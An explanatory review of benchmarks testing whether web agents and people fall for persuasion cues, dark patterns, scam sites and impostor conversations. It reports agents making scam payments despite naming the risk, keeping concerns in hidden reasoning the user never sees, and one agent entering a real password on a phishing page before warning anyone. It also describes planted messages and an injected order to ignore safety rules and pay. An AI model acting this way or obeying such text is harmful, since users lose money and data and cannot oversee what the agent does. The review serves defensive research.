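Boots's experiment is closer to fraud because an outside agent tries to get the recipient to exceed its user's permission. But the recipient could see that the user had not approved publication, whereas the clerk with the false invoice has permission to pay the supplier and is wrong only about whose account it is.

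## Which cues on a web page divert agents, and do people fall for the same ones?

A web agent works for its user, but strangers write much of what it reads, including reviews, profiles and advertisements. Some researchers have planted messages there that urge the agent to click on something. Others have tested people and agents on the same pages, using manipulative designs that companies already aim at human visitors.

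### Seven principles in planted messages

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested planted messages on copies of six well-known sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as finding a new deadline in an email. The page also contained a message that gave the agent a reason to click a button or link, which led to a site the attacker controlled. The researchers paired each of 18 tasks with each of 35 messages and ran all 630 pairs once on each of six models from 2025. The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

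The 35 messages paired each of Cialdini's seven principles with each of five techniques for manipulating models, such as fake reasoning steps or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Each principle therefore appeared in 540 runs (18 tasks × 5 techniques × 6 models).

| Principle | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 172 | 32% |
| Commitment | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 25% |
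| Scarcity | 130 | 24% |
| Authority | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | 113 | 21% |
| Unity | 99 | 18% |

Social proof succeeded 1.7 times as often as unity, a gap probably too large to be chance. The success rates of reciprocity, scarcity and authority are too close to rank. The order also differed between models. Authority worked best on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, while GPT-5 clicked most often on messages that used social proof or commitment.

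Every message used a persuasion principle, so these results can't show whether any principle helped the attacker. A plain button with a neutral label might have worked just as well. The paper's sample messages also differ in more than the principle they use. The social proof sample claims that other users finished the same task this way, and the commitment sample claims that the agent itself has always taken this step. Both present the click as a normal part of the task more directly than the liking and unity samples do, which may explain why social proof and commitment worked better.

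### Buttons, placement and fit with the task

Other changes to the planted messages had much larger effects than the choice of principle:

| Change | Success before | Success after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least to most effective principle, all tasks | 18% | 32% | 1.7 |
| Link to button, one email task (GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 6% | 46% | about 8 |
| Link to button, same task (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9% | 66% | about 7 |
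| General to task-specific wording, one calendar task | 3.3% | 18.6% | 5.6 |
| General to task-specific wording, one food delivery task | 6.7% | 16.7% | 2.5 |

The test of buttons used 35 matched pairs of messages, so differences in wording can't explain the result. Korgul and colleagues tailored the messages by changing at most a fifth of the text. For example, one message offered access to the meeting details instead of "the content". Tailoring didn't help against every model. DeepSeek-R1 clicked slightly less often on the tailored messages in the food delivery task, and GPT-5 never clicked on either version. Both tasks started from very low rates, which stayed below the benchmark's average of 25% even with tailoring.

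Placement also affected how often messages succeeded. On the copy of LinkedIn, where the task was to assess a job candidate, messages in the "About" section of the candidate's profile succeeded about half the time, compared with 4% or less for messages in a random post. An agent assessing a candidate has much more reason to read the profile than a random post. So although the researchers planted a message in every run, part of the difference is due to how likely the agent was to see it.

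Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Bots Take the Bait*, looked more closely at fit with the task. They tested five frameworks (programs that connect a model to a browser) on 500 tasks, such as shopping and filling in surveys. The pages contained pop-ups or extra form fields that asked for something risky, such as a card number, a download or access to the camera. On average, the agents complied in 67.5% of tasks. All five frameworks ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the success rates are dated.

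| Cue | Average success | Range across frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the request as the next step of the task | 76.0% | 73–79% |
| Claims to come from a trusted person or organisation | 75.8% | 68–85% |
| Promises a reward | 69.8% | 54–78% |
| Says that others have complied (social proof) | 65.2% | 60–73% |
| Urgency | 62.6% | 43–83% |

Urgency was the most effective cue in the Browser Use framework and the least effective in Skyvern-AI, although both ran on GPT-4o. A single ranking of tactics for GPT-4o would therefore be misleading, because the software around the model can move a tactic from first to last.

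How well the risky action fit the user's goal mattered more than the type of cue. When the action contradicted the goal, such as downloading a program during a task that ruled out downloads, the agents complied about 54% of the time. This rose to about 74% when the action seemed to fit the goal but went too far, and to 81% when it fully matched the goal and only the page's story was false.

By contrast, compliance fell by only two or three points when the story contradicted facts the agent already had. In some tasks, for example, the agent's instructions said that an account was in normal standing, while the page said that it was frozen. A clerk makes a similar mistake by not comparing the sender's address with the supplier's real one on file.

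Wu and colleagues then varied the wording at the end of a course registration form:

| Added wording | Success |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 55.0% |
| The steps complete the registration for this course | 78.4% |
| The steps are optional | 65.0% |
| The steps complete the registration for a different course | 48.4% |

More than half of the attempts succeeded with no added wording. The form had fields for the information, and the agent's job was to fill them in. The most persuasive wording added only 23 percentage points. The percentages for each framework are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests 12 runs per framework and 60 per wording. Even with so few runs, the 23-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two smaller differences from the control could easily be.

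They also removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the pages that claimed a trusted identity. The attacks' success rate fell by 14.3%, which probably means percentage points. This is better evidence about authority than the rates in the table of cues, because the two versions of each page differed only in those words. The small drop also means that most of these attacks would have worked without those words.

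Pages like these are simpler than real ones, so Wu and colleagues repeated their most effective combinations on 104 test pages copied from 26 real websites. The combinations' success rate fell by 12.4%, mainly because the agents got lost or clicked on the wrong element. In attempts where the agents either complied or refused, they still complied more than 70% of the time.

Human phishing studies also found that the story mattered more than the tactic. A request that fits what the target is already doing seems to work on both people and agents, but the reasons may differ. A person can mistake the request for something they were expecting, while an agent may just complete whatever form is in front of it.

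### Comparing two rankings of the principles

If persuasion principles had a fixed order of effectiveness for AI, different tests on models should produce similar rankings. The table ranks the principles by the successes that Korgul and colleagues counted and by the increases over the control that Meincke and colleagues found in chat models. A rank of 1 is the most effective, and tied principles share the average of their ranks.

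| Principle | Successes on web pages | Rank | Increase in chat (points) | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 172 | 1 | 19 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Commitment | 170 | 2 | 36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 3 | 7 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 12.25 |
| Scarcity | 130 | 4.5 | 9 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Authority | 130 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Liking | 113 | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
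| Unity | 99 | 7 | 22 | 2 | 5 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 43. Spearman's rank correlation turns this total into a number between −1 (opposite orders) and 1 (the same order). When both lists have the same pattern of ties, as here, the formula is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / 2S

where S measures how spread out the ranks are. To get S, we take each rank's distance from the average rank of 4, square it, and add up the results, which gives 27.5 for either list. So ρ = 1 − 43/55 ≈ 0.22.

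Unity accounts for 25 of the 43 in the sum of squared differences. If we leave it out and rerank the other six principles, the squared differences add up to 11 and S is 17, so ρ = 1 − 11/34 ≈ 0.68. The agreement looks much better, but we would be dropping unity because it is the principle on which the two rankings differ most. There is some independent reason to treat it separately, since the request came from a relative in the chat test and from a stranger claiming to share the agent's goal on the web pages. But the wording of the other principles also differed between the two studies.

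Neither correlation is statistically significant. The first, 0.22, is far below the 0.79 needed with seven principles, and the second is below the 0.89 needed with six. A rough 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with both strong agreement and strong disagreement. The first correlation also becomes negative, at about −0.3, if we measure the effect in chat by dividing each compliance rate by its control instead of subtracting the control.

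The two rankings agree no better than this even though both come from tests on AI models. So if one of them matched a human ranking, that would be weak evidence that people and agents respond to the same principles.

### People and agents on the same pages

A more direct approach is to give people and agents the same task on the same page. Researchers have done this with dark patterns, page designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance. Dark patterns are only a partial substitute for fraud, because they are usually created by companies rather than criminals and the losses tend to be small.

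For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added 123 dark patterns to 55 live websites. The 29 human participants thought they were in a shopping study, and 25 believed the patterns came from the websites. The table shows how often people and five agents fell for each type of pattern, excluding the few cases where they never reached one or didn't respond to it.

| Pattern | People | Agents, average | Agents, range |
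|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information, such as a fee behind a link | 82% | 90% | 85–92% |
| Option selected in advance | 56% | 75% | 63–87% |
| Confusing wording, such as a double negative | 53% | 55% | 48–66% |
| Advertisement disguised as part of the page | 40% | 34% | 16–55% |
| Wording that shames people who decline | 15% | 9% | 3–17% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 14% | 16% | 0–35% |
| Fake social proof | 9% | 7% | 6–7% |
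| Unnecessary step presented as compulsory | 8% | 12% | 8–17% |
| Unwanted option made more prominent | 0% | 1% | 0–5% |

People and agents had trouble with the same patterns. Across the nine patterns, the rank correlation between the columns for people and the average agent is 0.92, well above the about 0.70 needed for significance. To avoid the most effective patterns, they had to read carefully or take an extra step, like opening a link about fees or unticking a box. Open pressure, such as shaming or claims of popularity, rarely worked.

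No difference between people and an agent on any single pattern was statistically significant, but people and agents each met most patterns only about 30 to 45 times, so a gap of 20 points could easily go undetected. The scoring also makes hiding information look especially effective, because it counts anyone who never opened the text about the fee as deceived, even if the fee wouldn't have changed their decision. The human participants were aged 18 to 37 and shopped online every week, so the results don't show whether agents resemble older people.

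The way an agent reads the page also affected how often it was deceived. Claude Sonnet 4 fell for 7% of pop-up advertisements in Browser Use, which also reads the page's code, but 35% in a set-up that used only screenshots. A faint closing button is easier to find in code than in a picture. The pattern reversed for disguised advertisements, with the model falling for 53% in Browser Use and 16% with screenshots. In some of these cases, Browser Use had marked out the fake button for the model but not the small "Advertisement" label above it. Eyesight or attention might play a similar role in people, but human visitors don't read the page's code.

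Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found a much larger gap between people and agents. Most of their tests used 600 tasks on artificial shopping, booking and information sites. They recruited 200 people online and compared them with six agents:

| Pattern | People | Agents, range |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (such as adding items to the basket) | 55% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction (making the user's preferred choice difficult) | 44% | 86–100% |
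| Forced action (an unwanted step presented as compulsory) | 34% | 46–72% |
| Misdirection (visual tricks or confusing wording) | 23% | 47–66% |
| Urgency | 23% | 50–88% |
| Social proof | 18% | 60–94% |
| All patterns | 31% | 60–79% |

Neither people nor agents ended up with the unwanted result on matching pages without the patterns, so the patterns caused these failures. The course registration test doesn't support the same conclusion about its added wording, because 55% of attempts in the control succeeded without it.

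The patterns' order of effectiveness was also quite different for people and agents. The rank correlation between people and the average of the six agents was only 0.14. Social proof was the least effective pattern on people but the second most effective on agents.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 dark patterns on 22 people and six agents, most of which ran on models from 2024 or early 2025. Each pattern had its own website, and only about 11 people tried each site without an agent's help. The results are closer to those of Guo and colleagues. Both people and agents had trouble with pre-ticked boxes, trick questions, hidden information and requests for unnecessary personal data. All the agents and everyone in the human group resisted social proof, urgency and shaming.

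When the site slipped an extra item into the basket, seven in ten people avoided buying it, but all four agents that ran on Browser Use failed to. Claude 3.7 noted the duplicate item in its reasoning but still went on to the checkout. Two agents that OpenAI and Anthropic built specifically for computer use avoided the purchase. For some other patterns, such as the pre-ticked box, these two stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

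Tang and colleagues conclude that people fail because they skim pages and follow habits, while agents fail because they prioritize completing the task over protecting the user. The interviews and the agents' written reasoning fit this explanation. But people and models don't always report their reasons accurately, and OpenAI's agent, Operator, gave its reasons only after the task.

### The disagreement over social proof

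Social proof is the tactic for which people and agents seem either most alike or most different, depending on the study. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, GPT-5 fell for fake social proof 89% of the time and people 18% of the time, compared with 7% and 9% in tests by Guo and colleagues. Both studies used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, so the choice of models can't be the main reason the results conflict.

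The tasks may explain much of the difference. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a claim about popularity accompanies an offer of a free trial unrelated to the user's request. An agent that sticks to its instructions will decline the trial. Some of the tasks used by Cuvin and colleagues were vaguer, such as buying the "best" air fryer. Popularity is relevant to that choice, so an agent that believes what it reads has a reason to choose a product described as popular. Human shoppers may discount such claims because they have seen so many.

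Nobody has tested this explanation by showing agents the same page and varying how precise the user's instructions are. If it is right, the effect of social proof depends as much on what the user asked for as on whether the target is a person or a model.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft Research, partly tests this explanation. Agents chose restaurants or building contractors for customers, with precise instructions to find the cheapest business that met every requirement. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. As the explanation predicts, fake reviews had little effect on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But businesses with fake reviews or fake credentials received extra payments from two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, so precise instructions don't protect every agent.

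In the same market, response speed mattered more than any false claim. Agents accepted the first offer in 60–100% of cases and hardly ever accepted the third. According to *Magentic Marketplace*, the first business to respond had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the least affected case, GPT-4.1 in the contractor market accepted first offers 4.5 times as often as third offers. A dishonest seller could exploit this by replying quickly, without using any persuasion tactic.

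### Do more capable agents resist better?

Korgul and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which were best at completing ordinary tasks, clicked on relatively few planted messages (13% and 20%). In the simulated market, prompt injections often diverted every payment when the agent ran on GPT-4o or one of the small open models, but they had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A low attack success rate can also reflect an agent's incompetence. Llama 4 Maverick clicked on only 17% of the planted messages, fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks.

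Cuvin and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes agents more vulnerable to dark patterns. They compared four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest fell for about 40% of the patterns and the largest for 74%.

Incompetence may also explain part of this, since an agent that never reaches the checkout can't buy an unwanted extra. Cuvin and colleagues also tested six other open models, which failed outright in 10–70% of attempts. The totals suggest that "failure" here means the agent neither reached the user's goal nor fell for the pattern. If so, each of the six models fell for the pattern in 67–78% of the attempts that didn't fail, so the weaker models were no better at spotting manipulation and only finished less often.

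With a reasoning allowance of 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 2,048, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for more patterns, 71% instead of 58%, but completed fewer tasks. In one example, the model closed a pop-up with either allowance, but with the larger one it later recalled the pop-up as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised product. OpenAI's o3, however, was about equally vulnerable at every level of reasoning effort.

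Of the agents Guo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 avoided the most patterns, but its overall rate of 68.3% was close to the human rate of 67.5%. So in these tests, greater capability helped 2025 models resist messages that tried to pull them away from their task, but it didn't reliably help against designs built into the task itself. None of the studies includes a model released in 2026.

### Cues that people would probably ignore

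Studies that start from tactics known to work on people can't find weaknesses that only agents have. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by using a model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 negotiating strategies. A buyer agent then tried the strategies on a seller agent that had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller. Many of the strategies were absurd, such as citing an invented treaty that capped the price.

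When two GPT-5 agents negotiated without these strategies, neither lost money in 1,000 rounds. With the strategies, a seller running on GPT-5 accepted less than the beans were worth in 0.5% of negotiations, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for the small model Qwen3-4B. The models generally resisted familiar tactics such as appeals to authority, although Huang and colleagues give no separate loss rates for these tactics. They suggest that models are less prepared for tricks few people would believe because developers train and test them against tricks that work on people.

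They also say that a human seller would dismiss the strange strategies at once. That is plausible, but they tested no human sellers. If people do lose less to these strategies than agents do, a fraudster could attack agents in ways that decades of research on human victims would not have suggested.

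## What happens when an agent meets a complete scam?

Experiments on buttons, reviews and negotiating ploys test one part of a fraud at a time. A complete scam also has a story, a way to pay, and often someone who answers questions and asks again after a refusal. In 2026 several research teams tested agents on complete scams, some on fake websites and some in conversation with an impostor.

### Rebuilt scam sites

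Scam websites don't stay online for long, so *ScamWorld* rebuilt them. It started from 88,009 addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported, and produced 363 scam sites that work in an ordinary browser, along with 53 legitimate ones. An agent starts on one of the sites with a routine task, such as booking a rental or buying a course. It counts as deceived if it takes the scam's last step, usually a payment.

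Each scam site shows a sign of the fraud before that step, such as a deposit payable to a private individual or a withdrawal fee larger than the bonus it releases. The researchers had to add this sign to about half of the sites. On some of the originals, victims could discover the fraud only when the goods never arrived. In this respect, the rebuilt sites are easier to recognize as scams than real ones.

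Six recent models fell for between 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scams. They completed 94–100% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the safer models weren't just refusing all payments. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped and warned the user in 79% of the scams, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, which fell for 18%. In another tenth of the scams, Luna neither took the last step nor warned the user, mostly because of its own limitations, so its lead is smaller than the 11% suggests.

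Of the 363 scam sites, 186 fooled no model and 13 fooled all six. The most deceptive sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. A plausible web address under the site's own brand more than doubled the odds of deception. The closest human parallel is an accounts clerk who pays a false invoice because paying invoices is part of the job.

### Payments, passwords and alarms

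Agents took the last step in 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The rates by type of fraud show a similar contrast:

| Type of fraud | Agents deceived |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 34% |
| Goods or services that never arrive | 31% |
| Hidden subscription | 26% |
| Malicious download | 8% |
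| Credential phishing | 7% |

The last figure is above 2% presumably because one site can combine several kinds of fraud, and some phishing sites also take a payment.

On one investment site, the task was to activate a $200 plan that promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days. Five of the six models confirmed the payment. People also lose the most money to investment fraud, according to the FBI, but those losses partly reflect how much victims had to invest, so they are only loosely comparable to the models' results.

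People don't seem to share the agents' caution about passwords, since about a quarter of the German hospital staff submitted something on a fake login page. One possible explanation for the agents' caution is that developers train models to protect secrets, whereas users often ask them to make payments.

Alarming pages also rarely fooled agents. No model fell for a locked browser with an urgent warning, an invented account violation or a fake system alert, although the researchers had only six to nine sites of each type. A claim that the user's device had a virus or a fault fooled each model on one or two sites out of five. Tech support scams of this kind take money from many older people, and in the hospital a threat of loss worked better than a promise of gain. Agents may be less sensitive to threats than people are, or alarms may fail because they interrupt the user's task, whereas a fake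 checkout appears to complete it.

In other benchmarks, agents gave away sensitive data much more often. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, built 91 scam sites and gave four models a user's personal data, including a Social Security number, a payment card and a password. When given no advice about privacy, the agents sent the most sensitive items to the attacker in 54.5% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 93.1% with Gemini 3 Flash. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve recent models on plain sites with no hidden text or dark patterns. Agents leaked sensitive data on these sites too, even when instructed not to share it.

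Agents in ScamWorld never submitted a password, code or recovery phrase that the user's own instructions had supplied, so the explanation can't only be that an agent takes the user's data profile as permission to use it. The ScamWorld models are also newer, with Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in place of 3. Nobody has run the same models on both sets of sites, so we can't tell whether newer models are less likely to submit secrets or whether ScamWorld's phishing sites are easier to recognise.

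The control in the study by Roy and colleagues is hard to interpret. They report that the agents leaked nothing on ten honest sites that asked for the same data. If a leak means data reaching an attacker, an honest site could not produce one. If leaking nothing means that the agents withheld the data, they were refusing legitimate requests.

### Fake reviews and seals

Many scam sites display invented customer reviews, trust seals and pages about a team that doesn't exist. According to the usual account of social proof, the reviews should make visitors more willing to buy. ScamWorld removed the reviews, seals and team pages from some sites and compared 237 matched pairs of runs. The deception rate was five percentage points higher without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

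When the researchers asked the models directly about the sites, the models cited fake reviews as a reason for suspicion 74–96% of the time. Agents may therefore treat an invented review more as a sign of fraud than of popularity. This doesn't settle the disagreement between the dark-pattern studies about fake social proof, because the ScamWorld test removed reviews and seals together, and a seal signals authority rather than popularity. It also doesn't show that agents differ from people, since few phishing experiments have tested social proof on people.

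### The recognition-action gap

In a separate experiment, the ScamWorld researchers asked the models whether the site was legitimate or a scam instead of giving them the task. The table compares their answers with what the same models did while working on the task. "Avoided" means the agent didn't take the last step.

| Model | Identified when asked | Avoided while working | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
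| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 89% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 100% | 82% | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 99% | 77% | 22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 65% | 33 |
| All six | 97% | 78% | 19 |

The models recognized 95% of the sites that had fooled them as scams. A model's ability to identify scams is a poor guide to its safety. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the worst at identifying them but among the best at avoiding them.

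Part of the gap arises because the model learns from the question that a scam is possible. People in a laboratory who know they are looking for phishing have the same advantage. A one-sentence warning in the user's request prevented most of the failures in the three models that received it. The models also understood the frauds less well than the 97% suggests. Depending on the model, they named the actual mechanism on only a third to a half of the sites, and they often relied on signs such as the fake reviews.

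In 220 of the 492 episodes where the scam succeeded (45%), the agent had already named a specific risk during the task. One agent booking a rental questioned paying a private owner a deposit that the site said would not count towards the rent, but then paid it.

Agents that expressed any concern but went ahead usually gave the user's request as their reason (317 of 354). Agents that stopped often said the request did not cover the site's terms (1,230 of 1,700). On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the user had authorised, such as whether a $200 budget also allows an unexpected fee. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action.

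In 164 of the 220 cases, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning and not in its messages, so the user had no way of knowing about it.

Suspicion of a test does not seem to explain much of the agents' carelessness. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it was being tested in 70% of its episodes, but excluding every episode in which an agent mentioned an evaluation changed no model's rate by more than eight points. When the researchers told three models that the payments were real and irreversible, 77 failures became safe and 61 safe episodes became failures. These similar numbers suggest that the message had little effect and that many outcomes change from one run to the next.

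Roy and colleagues found a similar pattern with personal data. Even when told to stop and reflect before submitting anything, agents sent the most sensitive data in 35.9% of sessions where they called the site suspicious, compared with 66.1% where they voiced no suspicion. Suspicion was associated with safer behaviour but didn't reliably stop the agents. An obvious scam might cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

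In a third example, 1Password, which sells a password manager, gave eight models a simulated inbox, browser and password vault, and tested them in 30 workplace scenarios. In *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, Meller (2026) reports safety scores from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model had critical failures in every run. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* describes these failures as unsafe actions that could leak passwords, lose money or compromise systems. 1Password chose the scenarios and has a commercial interest in the problem, so the scores are less useful than the individual cases.

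In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 opened a link to a shared document, took the user's real password from the vault and entered it on an imitation of the company's site. It told the user that the address was false only after entering the password. In another, the user asked the agent to forward meeting notes to a coworker. The notes contained passwords, but all eight models forwarded them every time without mentioning this. Nobody had deceived the agent in the second case, so it is closer to an employee's carelessness than to fraud.

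People have a recognition-action gap too, since their performance on written phishing scenarios is a poor predictor of whether they fall for a real test email. Agents that cite the user's request as a reason to go ahead also resemble an employee who doubts a payment but makes it because the boss wants it. In executive impersonation, however, the fraudster fakes the boss's order, while here the user's request is real and the fraud is in the terms the site adds. The studies of victims didn't count how often people name a specific risk just before they pay, so there is no human figure to compare with the 45%.

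### An impostor who keeps talking

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against an impostor played by GPT-5.4. Unlike a website, the impostor can argue when the agent hesitates, as a human fraudster can. It poses as someone such as a parent or colleague, and adjusts its story when the agent refuses. The agent answers messages for its user and has simulated apps for banking, shopping, contacts and other purposes. An attack succeeds if the agent transfers money or reveals sensitive information.

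The benchmark has 320 scams, half in Chinese and half in English. The researchers tested 11 models, but they tested GPT-6 only in Chinese. The table shows attack success rates for eight of the models, with and without added prompt injection.

| Model | Chinese | Chinese with injection | English | English with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
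| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An agent can fall for few scams because it refuses too many requests, including honest ones. GPT-5.4 completed only 27.5% of honest requests in Chinese and refused 45%. Kimi-2.5 fell for twice as many scams (36.2%) but completed 95% of honest requests, so it was better at distinguishing scams from honest requests.

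By contrast, the scammer succeeded in only 4–5% of the 18,648 conversations simulated in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One model played the scammer and another the victim, in text alone and for at most ten turns. The victim's instructions described the situation as potentially suspicious, and some conversations broke down because of a model's safety rules. Yuan and colleagues warn against using their success rates to estimate how vulnerable deployed systems are. A model playing a wary victim is probably more like a model answering a direct question about a scam than like an agent handling someone's messages.

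In SEA, Chinese scams in the social domain, which includes impersonated relatives, had the highest success rate, at about 80%. People also respond strongly to familiar senders, but agents may do so for a different reason. In one conversation, GLM-5 answered the supposed mother as her son and told her that it had reached the hospital and was looking for parking. It may have been continuing a family scene rather than giving in to worry about a parent.

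### Small sums first

That conversation also shows how the scams escalate. The impostor said the father was in hospital and asked for a small fee. GLM-5 made six payments, rising from ¥50 to ¥5,000 and totalling ¥10,250. It refused a link requesting access to a payment account, which fits ScamWorld's contrast between payments and credentials.

The nearest human pattern is the commitment principle, but He et al. say that the agent fails because it judges each request separately and never considers the growing total. If commitment is at work, an agent should be more likely to send ¥3,000 after several small payments than when the same request comes first, whereas the earlier payments should make no difference if the agent judges each request separately.

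SEA doesn't include that comparison. The nearest thing is its sets of scams written by language models, which often asked for a large sum immediately. The most successful set deceived Qwen3-8B 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the scams people wrote. But the model-written scams also mentioned facts that weren't in the user's records and used obviously fake web addresses, so escalation may explain little of the gap.

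Making several requests also gives the fraudster several chances. If an agent agreed to each request independently 10% of the time, the fraudster would succeed at least once in 19% of conversations with two requests and 47% of conversations with six. A long scam can therefore have a high attack success rate even if making one payment doesn't make the agent more likely to make another. The same is true of people whom fraudsters contact repeatedly.

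### Checks that agents didn't make

The standard instructions in SEA required agents to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel, and the agents had tools for calling contacts and searching the web. Yet on the Chinese tasks, the 11 models made on average only about 14.5% of the relevant checks. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate, at 31.6%. GPT-6 made 13.8%, so its low attack success rate seems to come from general caution rather than from checking.

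Agents rarely checked honest requests either. Seed-2.0 completed all of them without verifying any. In ScamWorld, neither Kimi K3 nor Qwen3.8 Flash consulted other websites in 100 episodes where they were allowed to.

This looks like the clerk's failure to phone the supplier before paying, but the clerk's reasons may not apply to an agent. SEA didn't test whether agents skip checks for similar reasons, such as a bias toward finishing the task quickly.

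The scams come in four levels of difficulty:

| Level | What the impostor knows | What happens if the agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little | The real contacts deny the story |
| 2 | Basic facts about the family | The real contacts deny the story |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as past payments | Nobody answers, and searches find nothing |
| 4 | Detailed records | An accomplice confirms the story |

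Attack success rose sharply at level 3. He et al. conclude that access to verification is the main defence. That is hard to reconcile with how seldom the agents checked, because losing a way to verify can't do much harm to an agent that wasn't going to use it. At level 3, the impostor also knows more about the user, and the scams contain five to eight requests instead of one to three. The extra requests give each scam more chances to succeed, which alone could produce a large increase.

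*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with seven newer models, let the impostor send forged images, documents, websites and videos. Attack success ranged from 7.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Moving from level 2 to level 3 raised the average success rate only from 18.2% to 19.9%, while adding accomplices at level 4 raised it to 27.4%. Unavailable contacts may therefore matter less than SEA suggested, and false confirmation may matter more.

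The newer models made 50–81% of the checks, but those that checked more didn't reliably fall for fewer scams. GLM 5.3 Flash made 78% of the checks and fell for 30% of the scams, while Claude Opus 5 made 65% and fell for 7%. The tasks and checks differed from those used with older models, so we can't conclude from these rates that newer models check more.

An accomplice can make checking useless. In one SEA conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources about a supposed family emergency, but the fraudster controlled every reply, and the agent sent $6,550 in six payments. Forged documents can have the same effect. GPT-5.6-Sol took matching details in a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website as support for a fake travel offer, although the impostor had supplied all four.

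These cases have close human counterparts, such as a second approver who relies on the same forged invoice as the first. A person or an agent needs a source the fraudster doesn't control, however many other sources agree.

Forged content also seemed to help the impostor directly. In 86 of the level 3 scenarios, attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time without it and 29.2% with it, even though the agents checked more when it was present. The size of this effect is uncertain because the full set of level 3 scams in the main experiment also included forged content but succeeded only 19.9% of the time. The 86 scenarios, or the way the researchers ran them, may have been unusual.

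### Workplace scams in two languages

Workplace scams in SEA succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English. He et al. attribute the difference to language and culture, particularly where a scam uses authority at work. But they wrote the Chinese and English scenarios separately, with only five workplace scenarios in each language, so one set may simply contain better scams.

The follow-up supports this simpler explanation, because its workplace scams succeeded slightly more often in Chinese (25.6%) than in English (21.4%). Language also may not explain why English sites in ScamWorld fooled agents more often than others. A third of the English sites were investment scams, and within a single type of fraud the rates were close across languages. Evidence from people is no firmer, since the few phishing field experiments that tested for interactions with national culture didn't confirm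 any.

### Adding prompt injection

In the injection condition, the impostor added an instruction for the agent to ignore its safety rules and pay. In Chinese, eight of the 11 models became more vulnerable and three became less vulnerable. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 35.0% to 15.6%. He and colleagues suggest that Opus detected the injected text and became more cautious about the whole conversation.

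Like Opus, people can become more suspicious when a message combines several kinds of pressure, as they did in the sorting experiment by Lawson and colleagues. GPT-5.4's reaction has no good human counterpart. A clerk might obey a manager's order to skip a check, but wouldn't mistake a sentence in a stranger's message for an instruction from the employer.

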